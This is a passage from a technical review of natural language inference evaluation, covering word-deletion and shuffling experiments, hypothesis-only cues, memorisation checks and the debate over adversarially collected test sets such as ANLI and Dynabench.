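*NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) tested the consistency of large language models by splitting SNLI hypotheses into their smallest claims. For example, "Two dogs are running outdoors" includes the claims that there are two dogs and that they are outdoors. A model that labels the whole hypothesis as entailed should label each claim as entailed too. The models often broke such rules despite good accuracy, and their accuracy did not fully predict their consistency.

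Outside NLI, Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change. They compared each model's answer to the original question with its most common answer across all versions of the question. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using the most common answer raised accuracy by only half a point but changed the grade on 16.5% of the questions.

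Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, report a much closer link between accuracy and consistency. They ran nine models on six datasets, none of them for NLI, and varied the wording, the examples in the prompt and other settings. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in how often a model gave the same answer under all 24 settings. But the datasets ranged from easy film reviews to graduate-level science, and a strong correlation is easier to get across such a range than across models on one task. On the reading test BoolQ, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger gave fully consistent answers on 78% of the items and the smaller on 56%.

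## Deleting or shuffling words, from BERT to the models of 2026

A reworded hypothesis still contains everything a reader needs to work out the label. Several researchers have instead deleted or shuffled words until a reader can hardly work it out, and then measured models' accuracy. As with the hypotheses that Gupta and colleagues sorted alphabetically, a high score is a warning that the model may not be relying on what the sentences mean.

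### Shuffled words

In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues shuffled the premise and hypothesis of each item a hundred times, each time leaving no word in its original position. One hypothesis, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI still predicted "entailment" for this hypothesis and an equally scrambled premise, as it had for the intact item.

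RoBERTa got 90.6% of the intact MNLI items right, but for 98.7% of them it gave the correct label to at least one of the hundred shuffles. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because random guessing would score about 100% on this measure. The probability of guessing wrong on all hundred shuffles is (2/3)^100, which is practically zero.

The average over all shuffles is more informative. RoBERTa correctly labeled 70.7% of the shuffled versions of items it had got right intact, compared with 68.9% for BART and 77.5% for DistilBERT on the items they had got right. A model that ignored word order would have scored 100%, so these models use it to some extent. When the items RoBERTa originally got wrong are included, its accuracy on a typical shuffle works out at about 67%, twice what guessing would get.

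Two NLI experts labelled 200 shuffled items and got 58% and 38% right. Sinha and colleagues had picked these items because RoBERTa got them all right, so its score can't be fairly compared with the experts' scores. The experts' scores do show that people find the labels hard to recover.

Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to make its predictions on shuffled items as uncertain as possible. Afterwards, only 32.8% of the MNLI items had at least one shuffled version that the model labelled correctly, while accuracy on intact items stayed at about 91%. RoBERTa can evidently learn to recognise shuffled text, but this does not necessarily make it more sensitive to word order in ordinary sentences.

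### Deleted word classes

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted whole classes of words, such as nouns or verbs. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.7% to 69.8% without nouns and to 74.0% without verbs. On the first round of ANLI, a RoBERTa-large model trained on ANLI and three other datasets fell from 73.8% to 43.7% without nouns and to 35.5% with the words in random order. Talman and colleagues concluded that ANLI is the better benchmark and recommended such deletions as a "crash test" for new datasets.

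One of the MNLI items that BERT got right with the nouns deleted has the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". The correct label is contradiction, and a careful reader could probably guess it, since "not all" and "every single" conflict whatever the missing nouns are. Some of BERT's accuracy without nouns may therefore come from sound inference on the remaining words.

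Deleting adverbs lowered BERT's score by 11.3 points, although the test items contain less than a quarter as many adverbs as nouns. Tagging software usually labels "not" and "never" as adverbs, so this deletion probably removed many negations.

In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) extended the experiment to eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes MNLI. With nouns removed from the text, RoBERTa-base lost 15 points on MNLI but only 7 on judging whether film reviews were positive. Its accuracy on RTE, an older inference dataset with two labels, fell to 53.8%, close to chance.

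They also considered whether RoBERTa could be filling in the missing words, as it learned to do in pre-training. In sentences from a paraphrase dataset, it predicted a hidden noun correctly 34.1% of the time, but only 14.7% of the time when the other nouns were missing too. Filling in words can therefore explain only part of the accuracy that remains after deletion.

### Wording cues in the hypotheses

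Another source of surviving accuracy is the way people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. As Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, the workers often used the same few strategies. An SNLI premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, who is talking to two men on a loading dock, has these hypotheses:

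- Entailment: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The description is vaguer than the premise.
- Neutral: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The worker added a purpose.
- Contradiction: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The worker added a negation.

The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Bowman and colleagues gave their annotators an example about two dogs in a field, in which the entailed hypothesis uses vaguer terms ("animals outdoors") and the neutral one adds a purpose ("to catch a stick").

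Individual cues are rare. "Because" is typical of neutral hypotheses, but only 4.1% of those in MNLI contain it. Together, though, the cues make many labels predictable. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier that got 67.0% right on SNLI and 53.9% on matched MNLI, where always giving the most common label would score about 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a neural network that got 55.5% on matched MNLI and did better than always giving the most common label on six of ten datasets.

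A more recent classifier of this kind scored 54.3% on MNLI but only 42% to 43% on the three rounds of ANLI. ANLI's annotators had to fool a model, so they had less reason to use obvious cues.

A dataset can contain cues that a model with access to both sentences doesn't rely on. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) selected SNLI items likely to contain cues and rewrote the premises so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypotheses and their cues intact. A model that only followed the cues would have failed, but RoBERTa-base averaged 73%, though it scored only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger regard a high hypothesis-only score as a warning sign about models trained on a dataset, but think it proves nothing about them by itself.

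Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that models trained on MNLI relied more on cues. They replaced each premise with one from another item, which makes almost every pair neutral. The input is still two ordinary sentences, so unfamiliarity can't explain the model's answer, as it might after deletions. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa changed their original answers of "entailment" or "contradiction" in only 64% to 79% of cases. On RTE, which has weaker cues, they did so in 97% to 100%.

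In all three model families, the large version trained on MNLI changed its answer less often than the base version. Larger models are usually more accurate, so benchmark accuracy would poorly predict which models use the premise. But the problem is easy to reduce. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs to the training data of another model, T5-large, it changed its answer in 99.7% of cases instead of 71.5%, with no loss of accuracy on MNLI.

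*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) describes a similar reliance on SNLI cues. With uninformative premises, RoBERTa was 23.3 points more accurate on hypotheses with known cues than on those without them, where it did worse than guessing.

### Measuring what a model keeps

Raw drops in accuracy can be misleading when models start at different distances above chance. With nouns deleted, BERT lost 13.9 points on MNLI and RoBERTa-large lost 12.9 on the second round of ANLI. But BERT had started 50 points above chance and RoBERTa-large only 16, so BERT lost about 28% of its margin over chance and RoBERTa-large lost about 80%.

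In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead calculate the share of above-chance performance that a system keeps,

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s_clean is the score on intact items, s_pert the score on damaged ones, and c the score from guessing. For example, RoBERTa-base scores 87.8% on intact MNLI items and 72.8% without nouns. With three labels, c is 33.3%, so

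R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 = 72%.

They compared fine-tuned BERT-type models with eight language models prompted to choose one of the three labels. Damaged text makes many of the prompted models favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items when the nouns were removed, compared with 52% when the items were intact. Calculated from raw accuracy, its R would be only 22%, but part of the loss in accuracy comes from this shift towards one answer.

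To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis average the model's score for each answer over all items in a condition, subtract that average, and take the answer with the highest remaining score. If "neutral" scores highly on every item, the correction selects it only where its score is unusually high. DeepSeek's R then rises to 49%. The corrected figure shows how much relevant information the model still picks up, but anyone using the model on damaged text would get the lower, raw accuracy.

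In the table, accuracy is for intact items and R is for the same items with their nouns deleted. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

| System | MNLI accuracy | MNLI R | ANLI accuracy | ANLI R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
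| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, reasons first | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly keep 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size seems to matter little, since the two OLMo models are almost equally robust on MNLI. When all the words are shuffled, the six language models with corrected scores keep 32% to 52% on MNLI and 2% to 26% on ANLI.

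The RoBERTa row combines two models, because the ANLI figures come from the larger one that Nie and colleagues trained. In a rerun of the 2021 test, that model scored 46.5% on the first round of ANLI with nouns deleted, but 34.7% and 33.8% on the other two, about what guessing would achieve.

Across the nine rows, accuracy on intact MNLI items has a rank correlation of +0.77 with R on MNLI, so the more accurate systems tend to hold up best when nouns are deleted. This may mean that these systems are better at using cues, though in many studies it would count as evidence that accuracy predicts robustness.

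Grok 4.7 is the only model that reasons before answering, and it keeps nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution about this result because they tested Grok on only 400 items per task. Their figures show Mistral keeping 1.6 times as much on MNLI as on ANLI, although they say that every system except Grok keeps at least twice as much. The gap between the two tasks is 5 points for Grok and 13 for Mistral, and by a rough calculation the difference between those gaps is about one standard error.

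Neither Grok nor Mistral returned the scores needed to correct for answer bias. The lack of correction may have shrunk both gaps, since DeepSeek's figure for MNLI would be less than half as large without it. It is too early to conclude that reasoning removes the contrast between the two benchmarks.

### Memorisation

MNLI has been public for years, so language models may have seen its items in pre-training and might recognise them even with words missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

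- They hid one word of an item and asked Qwen to supply it. When the word did not occur elsewhere in the item, Qwen succeeded on 29% of MNLI items and on 27% to 34% in the ANLI rounds.
- They measured how probable the least expected words of each item were to OLMo 3 32B, since high values suggest familiar text. The first two rounds of ANLI had the highest values.
- They searched a public collection of OLMo training data for 13-word sequences from the items. They found 21% of the MNLI premises and over 70% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia.

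ANLI therefore seems about as familiar to these models as MNLI, or more so, yet their accuracy drops far more on it. Accuracy also held up no better on items whose premise was in the training data. Of 80 comparisons between those items and the rest, 7 had a confidence interval that excluded zero, with some differences in each direction, and chance would produce about 4.

These comparisons cover only premises. To memorise an answer, a model must have seen the hypothesis with its label, and the search found only 18 of the 448 long MNLI hypotheses, too few to compare. The search would also have missed reformatted copies. RoBERTa's results are better evidence against memorisation, because it learned the task from MNLI's training items, not the test items, and it keeps more of its MNLI performance than any of the language models.

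### Easy and hard items

If wording cues explain the accuracy that remains after words are deleted or shuffled, items with strong cues should lose less than the others. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis called an item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right, and hard otherwise. On MNLI, Qwen and both OLMo models lost less accuracy on easy items than on hard ones. For OLMo 3 32B, the difference was 7.5 points with nouns removed, 10.2 with words shuffled and 18.1 with the premise removed.

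When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, the pattern reversed, and the three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items. The contradiction about the bamboo sticks illustrates why. Without nouns, it reads "A is not taking for any of her", where "not" still suggests a contradiction. With only nouns and verbs, it reads "woman is taking money sticks", which lacks that cue.

But "not" is part of the sentence's meaning as well as a cue. Without it, the fragment agrees with a premise in which the woman is selling sticks, so even a model that understood negation perfectly would get the label wrong. The reversal is consistent with the model using shortcuts but doesn't prove it. The results without a premise are better evidence, because the model sees only the hypothesis.

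The other models did not follow this pattern consistently. With nouns removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference.

Cues in the hypothesis also can't explain all of the performance that remains after words are deleted. Qwen keeps 63% of its above-chance performance on MNLI without nouns, but only 27% without the premise, so the remaining words of the premise must help a good deal. Without the premise, three of the six models with corrected scores keep a larger share of their above-chance performance on ANLI than on MNLI. GPT-4o keeps 37% on ANLI and 26% on MNLI, perhaps because its training data included some of the facts in the Wikipedia passages.

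### Newly written items

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not in the test wrote most of the hypotheses, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 under instructions that excluded the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items pair sentences from earlier and later versions of the same article.

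If the models were robust on MNLI because of memorisation, they should lose that robustness on both kinds of new item, whereas if they were robust because of cues, they should keep more of it on the MNLI-style items than on the other kind. The table gives R for each kind.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
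| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | Not tested | Not tested |

When nouns are removed, all eight models keep more accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones, but the seven models tested with only nouns and verbs show the reverse. On the MNLI-style items, removing nouns also lowered accuracy by 11 to 28 points less on easy items than on hard ones, even for the hosted models that had shown no such effect on MNLI itself.

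The sets are small, so each difference between the two styles without nouns has a standard error of about 8 points, by a rough calculation. DeepSeek's difference of 4 points could easily be chance, while Qwen's 25 points are hard to attribute to chance. The agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight were tested on the same items.

Most items had a label from only one of 14 volunteers, none of them a native English speaker. The researchers dropped items whose labels didn't match the intended one. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items, compared with 54.3% on MNLI, so these items have stronger cues than MNLI and probably exaggerate the cues' effect.

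Even so, the cues account for only part of the contrast between MNLI and ANLI. Without nouns, the eight language models keep on average 54% on MNLI and 25% on ANLI, a gap of 29 points, but the average gap between the two kinds of new item is only 13 points. The classifier does about equally badly on ANLI and on the cue-free items (41.9%), but the models keep 48% on the cue-free items, almost twice as much as on ANLI. Something else about ANLI, perhaps its difficulty or its long premises, must make it more fragile. On MNLI, the models may also use cues that the classifier can't detect, such as the overlap between premise and hypothesis.

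Prior knowledge can also make a benchmark robust to deleted text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five of the models on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset in which the wording of the questions reveals little about the answers. Without the evidence, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, probably because they had already learned many of the answers.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the accuracy models keep on familiar benchmarks after words are deleted or shuffled reflects shortcuts more than memorisation, and is better evidence about the benchmark than about the model. They do not conclude that the models can't draw inferences. Every language model scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items, so they can find the right answer without the best-known cues, at least on fairly easy items. But a high MNLI score doesn't show whether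 a model draws the inference or uses the cues.

They used only one prompt for each task, and different wording could change the scores. They recommend publishing a hypothesis-only analysis with any robustness result on an NLI benchmark and, where possible, testing on items written after the models' training data were collected.

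## ANLI and the dispute over adversarial test sets

Models keep much less of their accuracy on ANLI than on MNLI when nouns are missing, and wording cues explain only part of the difference. Unlike MNLI's, ANLI's test sets contain only items that a BERT or RoBERTa model got wrong, so a low score on ANLI doesn't mean the same thing as a low score on MNLI. Researchers disagree about how to interpret low ANLI scores.

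### Writing items to fool a model

Nie and colleagues hired crowd workers to write hypotheses that a model would misclassify. Each writer received a premise and a target label. A round of collection had four steps:

1. The writer submits a hypothesis and sees the probability that the model gives to each label. If the model picks the target label, the writer tries again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds.
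2. If the model picks a different label, the writer explains why it may have failed.
3. Two other people check the label, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. The item survives if two of these verifiers agree with the writer.
4. The researchers put some of the surviving items into development and test sets. They use the rest for training, along with the items that the model got right, and train a stronger model for the next round.

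In round 1 the model was BERT-large, fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI. In round 2 it was a group of RoBERTa-large models whose training data also included FEVER and the round 1 items. A randomly chosen model from the group answered each time, so that writers couldn't exploit a single model's quirks. For round 3, Nie and colleagues added the round 2 items to the training data and took premises from news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia.

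One premise from round 2 defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat and contrasts it with ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The writer, whose target label was contradiction, submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." RoBERTa predicted entailment, perhaps because most of these words also occur in the premise. The first verifier chose contradiction, the second chose neutral, and the third chose contradiction, so the item stayed in the dataset. The vote for neutral had some basis, since some melee weapons, such as spears, can also be thrown.

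Fooling the models became harder after round 1. Verifiers confirmed a model error for 18.3% of the hypotheses in round 1, but only 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3. The average time spent on each confirmed error rose from 199 seconds in round 1 to 355 in round 2, then fell to 284 in round 3.

### MNLI accuracy as a predictor of ANLI accuracy

The table gives three-label accuracy, for which random guessing scores 33%. The MNLI scores are for the matched set.

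| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all of ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
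| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all of ANLI | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all of ANLI | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |

BERT scores zero on round 1 by design, because the test set contains only items that this copy of BERT got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, gets 47.6% of them right. It leads BERT by only 4.1 points on MNLI, so the round 1 scores greatly exaggerate the difference between the two models. In rounds 2 and 3, where the writers were trying to fool RoBERTa, BERT leads by 3.5 and 6.7 points despite its lower MNLI score.

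The RoBERTa models that served as targets score 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3. They get some items right because each item had to fool only one copy. But their scores are well below chance, so the copies must share most of their mistakes. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers found weaknesses of RoBERTa in general.

Adding FEVER and ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raises its score from 25.4% to 48.9% on ANLI round 2 and from 22.1% to 44.4% on round 3, but raises its MNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points. Adding FEVER alone makes almost no difference on those two rounds. MNLI accuracy therefore gives almost no indication of whether a RoBERTa model has learned to handle ANLI items.

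MNLI accuracy predicts ANLI accuracy somewhat better when the models have the same training data. The three models trained on all four datasets rank in the same order on ANLI round 1 as on MNLI, but XLNet overtakes RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3. This is weak evidence about which model is better at inference, because XLNet's 3.9-point lead on round 3 is about twice its standard error and the items were written to fool RoBERTa.

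Some of the improvement from ANLI training may come from cues in the hypotheses. Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa models on the hypotheses alone.

| RoBERTa, training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | Hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | Both sentences | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

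Giving the model the premise adds only 2.6 points on round 2 and 1.6 on round 3. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test items and not to bad training data, since RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone still reaches 86.3% on MNLI. That is about as good as BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI, which together have almost six times as many items. Their explanation is plausible, but a model that learned mainly from the wording of ANLI's hypotheses could produce the same scores. Comparing which items the model gets right with and without the premise would help settle the question, but the published totals don't allow this.

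Schlegel and colleagues warn that a near-chance score on partial input doesn't prove that a dataset is free of cues. The first row also illustrates this: a hypothesis-only model does no better than guessing on ANLI when trained on SNLI and MNLI, but clearly better after training on ANLI.

Models may also learn the habits of individual writers. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test sets, so no model trained on those writers' items. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI does about as well on these items (31.4%) as on the whole test set (31.1%). With ANLI in the training data, it scores 49.7% on these items and 53.7% overall, and the gap is 5.1 points for BERT and 3.1 for XLNet. All three models show a gap after training on ANLI and little or none without it, though Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible.

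### Whether ANLI training made models more robust

Nie and colleagues also tested their models on the stress tests with added phrases, misspellings and replaced words, and on SNLI-Hard, the part of SNLI that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The table compares RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER with RoBERTa trained on those three datasets plus ANLI. For stress tests with matched and mismatched versions, the scores are for the matched version.

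| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-Hard | 84.5% | 84.7% | +0.2 |
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% | +18.5 |
| Antonymy | 81.6% | 85.9% | +4.3 |
| Length mismatch | 88.0% | 88.4% | +0.4 |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% | +0.3 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2% | 86.3% | +0.1 |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% | −0.5 |

Nie and colleagues say that ANLI training appears particularly useful for numerical reasoning, antonymy, negation and word overlap. Their results support this only for numerical reasoning and antonymy. The large gain on numerical reasoning makes sense because many ANLI items depend on dates, ages and quantities. The model still scores almost 30 points lower on items with an added phrase containing "not" than it does on MNLI.

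The models had an advantage because Nie and colleagues first tuned them on each stress test's development set. The older systems in their comparison come from the papers that introduced the tests, so the improvement over those systems may overstate what ANLI contributed. The comparison between the two RoBERTa models is fairer if both had the same tuning.

It is unclear whether "tuning" meant training on the development items or only choosing settings. In the inoculation experiments, the older ESIM network closed most of its gap on word overlap and negation after training on just 100 items, so RoBERTa's low scores on both tests suggest that the tuning was light. If the tuning did include training, the score of 80.6% on numerical reasoning would be less impressive, because three simple rules that never compare two numbers get 82%.

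ANLI training therefore seems to help with some skills that ANLI exercises, without making a model robust in general. This fits the finding that RoBERTa with ANLI training responded better to changes of word pair but hardly better to changes of context.

### The case against testing on a model's mistakes

A little arithmetic shows why a test set of this kind can mislead. Let A be the model that people tried to fool and B another model. If the test consists of ordinary items that A gets wrong, B's score is

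1 − P(A and B both wrong) / P(A wrong).

When a test contains only items that model A got wrong, another model's score depends heavily on how much its mistakes overlap with A's. Suppose A gets 10% of ordinary items wrong and B gets 15% wrong. If their mistakes are independent, B scores 85% on the test and A scores zero, although A is more accurate on ordinary items. If a third model, C, also gets 10% of ordinary items wrong but shares nine tenths of its mistakes with A, it scores only 10%.

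Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial test sets partly for this reason. Researchers could reach the top of a leaderboard with a model that makes different mistakes from A's but no fewer, for instance by avoiding the text on which A was pre-trained. Selecting items that A gets wrong also tends to remove the phenomena A already handles well. If A handles passives perfectly, the test will contain few items that require understanding them, and a new model that can't handle passives will lose few points.

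Bowman and Dahl propose four requirements for a benchmark:

- A better score should be strong evidence that the model is better at the task.
- The labels should be correct and unambiguous.
- The test should be large and hard enough to detect differences that matter.
- The benchmark should not reward harmful social biases.

Bowman and Dahl argue that adversarial collection doesn't help to meet any of their criteria for a good benchmark. They would rather improve ordinary benchmarks and hold occasional adversarial competitions alongside them. ANLI's small size is also a limitation. If two models each score around 50% on one round and we treat their scores as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about two points.

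Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the unfairness directly using an automatic filter called AFLite. The filter trains 64 simple classifiers on a partly fine-tuned model's internal vectors for random samples of the training data, removes every item that at least three quarters of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the remaining items. They used each of 18 models to build a filtered version of the MNLI development set, then tested all 18 models on every version.

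On the full set, most of the models score between 80% and 90%. On the version filtered with the strongest model, a large DeBERTa, none scores above 45%. The ranking also changes between versions, partly because models with such similar scores can easily change places by chance. But chance can't explain why nearly every model fell several places, and none rose, when the filter used the same pre-trained network as that model.

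AFLite filters existing items automatically, whereas ANLI's writers wrote new ones that other people checked, so the two methods may not distort the results equally. Phang and colleagues also tested their models on ANLI after fine-tuning them on SNLI and MNLI. About half did no better than guessing on round 1. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored near chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better, while RoBERTa-large scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues consider this limited evidence because ANLI's writers tried to fool only two kinds of model. They advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the same model that its writers tried to fool.

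Drawing on the theory of human testing, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is evidence of ability only under stated assumptions about how ability produces answers. Most AI benchmarks rest on the implicit assumption that a score is the true ability plus random error that averages zero. Jo and Wilson don't discuss ANLI, but its design clearly breaks this assumption for BERT in round 1. The items were included because BERT got them wrong, so any chance errors it made are built into the test and don't average out.

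Bowman (2021) goes further in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* and calls absolute scores on such test sets meaningless as measures of capability. If a model makes any mistakes, one can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero. One could build such a test for a careful person too, because even careful people sometimes disagree with the majority label. Bowman objects to papers that cite ANLI as proof that language models ignore negation without mentioning how its items were created. He leaves open whether adversarial test sets are suitable for comparing models.

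Bowman also criticises researchers who present the failures of old models as limits of current ones. In a sample of ten papers analysing pre-trained models at a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. He suggests that anyone reporting a failure should name the kind of model and say whether it is much weaker than the best available and whether the test was meant to trick it or a similar model. For ANLI, this means that anyone reporting RoBERTa's 48.9% on round 2 should also say that people wrote the items to fool RoBERTa.

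### The case for collecting against a model

Researchers who favour adversarial collection accept several of these objections. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) introduced a website where people try to fool current models on NLI and other tasks. They argue that static benchmarks quickly stop being useful and that models with high scores on them still fail in simple ways. They also consider a model's worst-case performance more interesting than its average performance, because people may rely on the model in critical systems.

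Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things from a test set. ANLI isn't a representative sample of ordinary text, so it can't show how often a model errs on such text. It can still reveal a lot about a model's weaknesses because people searched for them when writing the examples, even if the resulting score has no simple meaning.

Kiela and colleagues answer several of the objections as follows:

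- Writers might produce unnatural text. They recommend combining adversarial items with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources.
- The items might depend too much on the target model. They began a fourth NLI round with two different architectures as targets, and suggest using several of the best models at once.
- Later models might have other weaknesses. They call this a "very valid criticism" and hope that a varied group of good models is a reasonable approximation.
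- A changing benchmark makes comparisons difficult. They would test models on all earlier rounds and on good static tests as well.
- Verified adversarial items cost about $1.00 each, compared with $0.64 for MNLI and $0.50 for SNLI. They hope that the benchmark will last long enough to justify the expense.

Using several architectures should reduce the unfairness to any one of them, but it can't make the sample representative. Kiela and colleagues also say that ANLI's results don't differ dramatically across models, which is hard to reconcile with the round 1 scores of 0% for BERT and 47.6% for RoBERTa.

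Dynabench offers another measure, the share of attempts on which people fool the model. This measure includes failed attempts, so the model isn't scored on a set chosen for its mistakes. But the result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Kiela and colleagues report a verified error rate of 33.2% for NLI, whereas Nie and colleagues report 9.5% for ANLI as a whole. Dynabench had only about a thousand more NLI examples than ANLI's three rounds, far too few to account for the difference, so the two rates must have different denominators. Both rates also depend on how skilled and persistent the writers are.

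*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) later added a service to the platform that runs submitted models and measures their memory use, speed and robustness as well as accuracy. *Dynatask* (2022) is a framework for creating new tasks on the platform.

The best experimental support for adversarial collection concerns training data. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of collecting hypotheses for ten premises over 20 rounds. One group of writers worked without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each method produced about 7,000 verified items for a two-label task. The researchers then trained RoBERTa-large on each set and tested it on about 1,000 items that NLI researchers had written for the same premises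 without a model.

Over the first four rounds, training on the items written without a model gave the best results. By round 20, the items written against the retrained model were ahead, and RoBERTa trained on them made 26% fewer errors than RoBERTa trained on the items written without a model. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the comparison model. Crowd workers averaged 93.2%.

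Training on these items also helped ALBERT, which has a different architecture. It scored 85.8% after training on them and 83.1% after training on the items written without a model. This advantage is about half as large as RoBERTa's, so some of the benefit may be specific to the kind of model the writers were trying to fool.

Because training and test items shared the same ten premises, the experiment shows that adversarial collection can cover a few passages more thoroughly, but not that it makes a model more robust elsewhere. On HANS and on mismatched MNLI, all three RoBERTa models did about as well as the model before the extra training. RoBERTa evidently didn't learn to handle the sentence structures in HANS from twenty rounds of adversarial collection. The result also doesn't refute Bowman and Dahl's argument, since items can be good for training even if they are bad for measuring. Wallace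 and colleagues themselves tested their models on items written without trying to fool any model.

### What ANLI items contain

For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist spent several hundred hours sorting all 3,200 ANLI development items by the kinds of reasoning that determine the label. An item can belong to several categories.

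| Kind of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inferences, such as negation, "and", comparisons and more general terms | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what an expression refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Wordplay, implied meaning and changes of sentence structure | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
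| Outside knowledge and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

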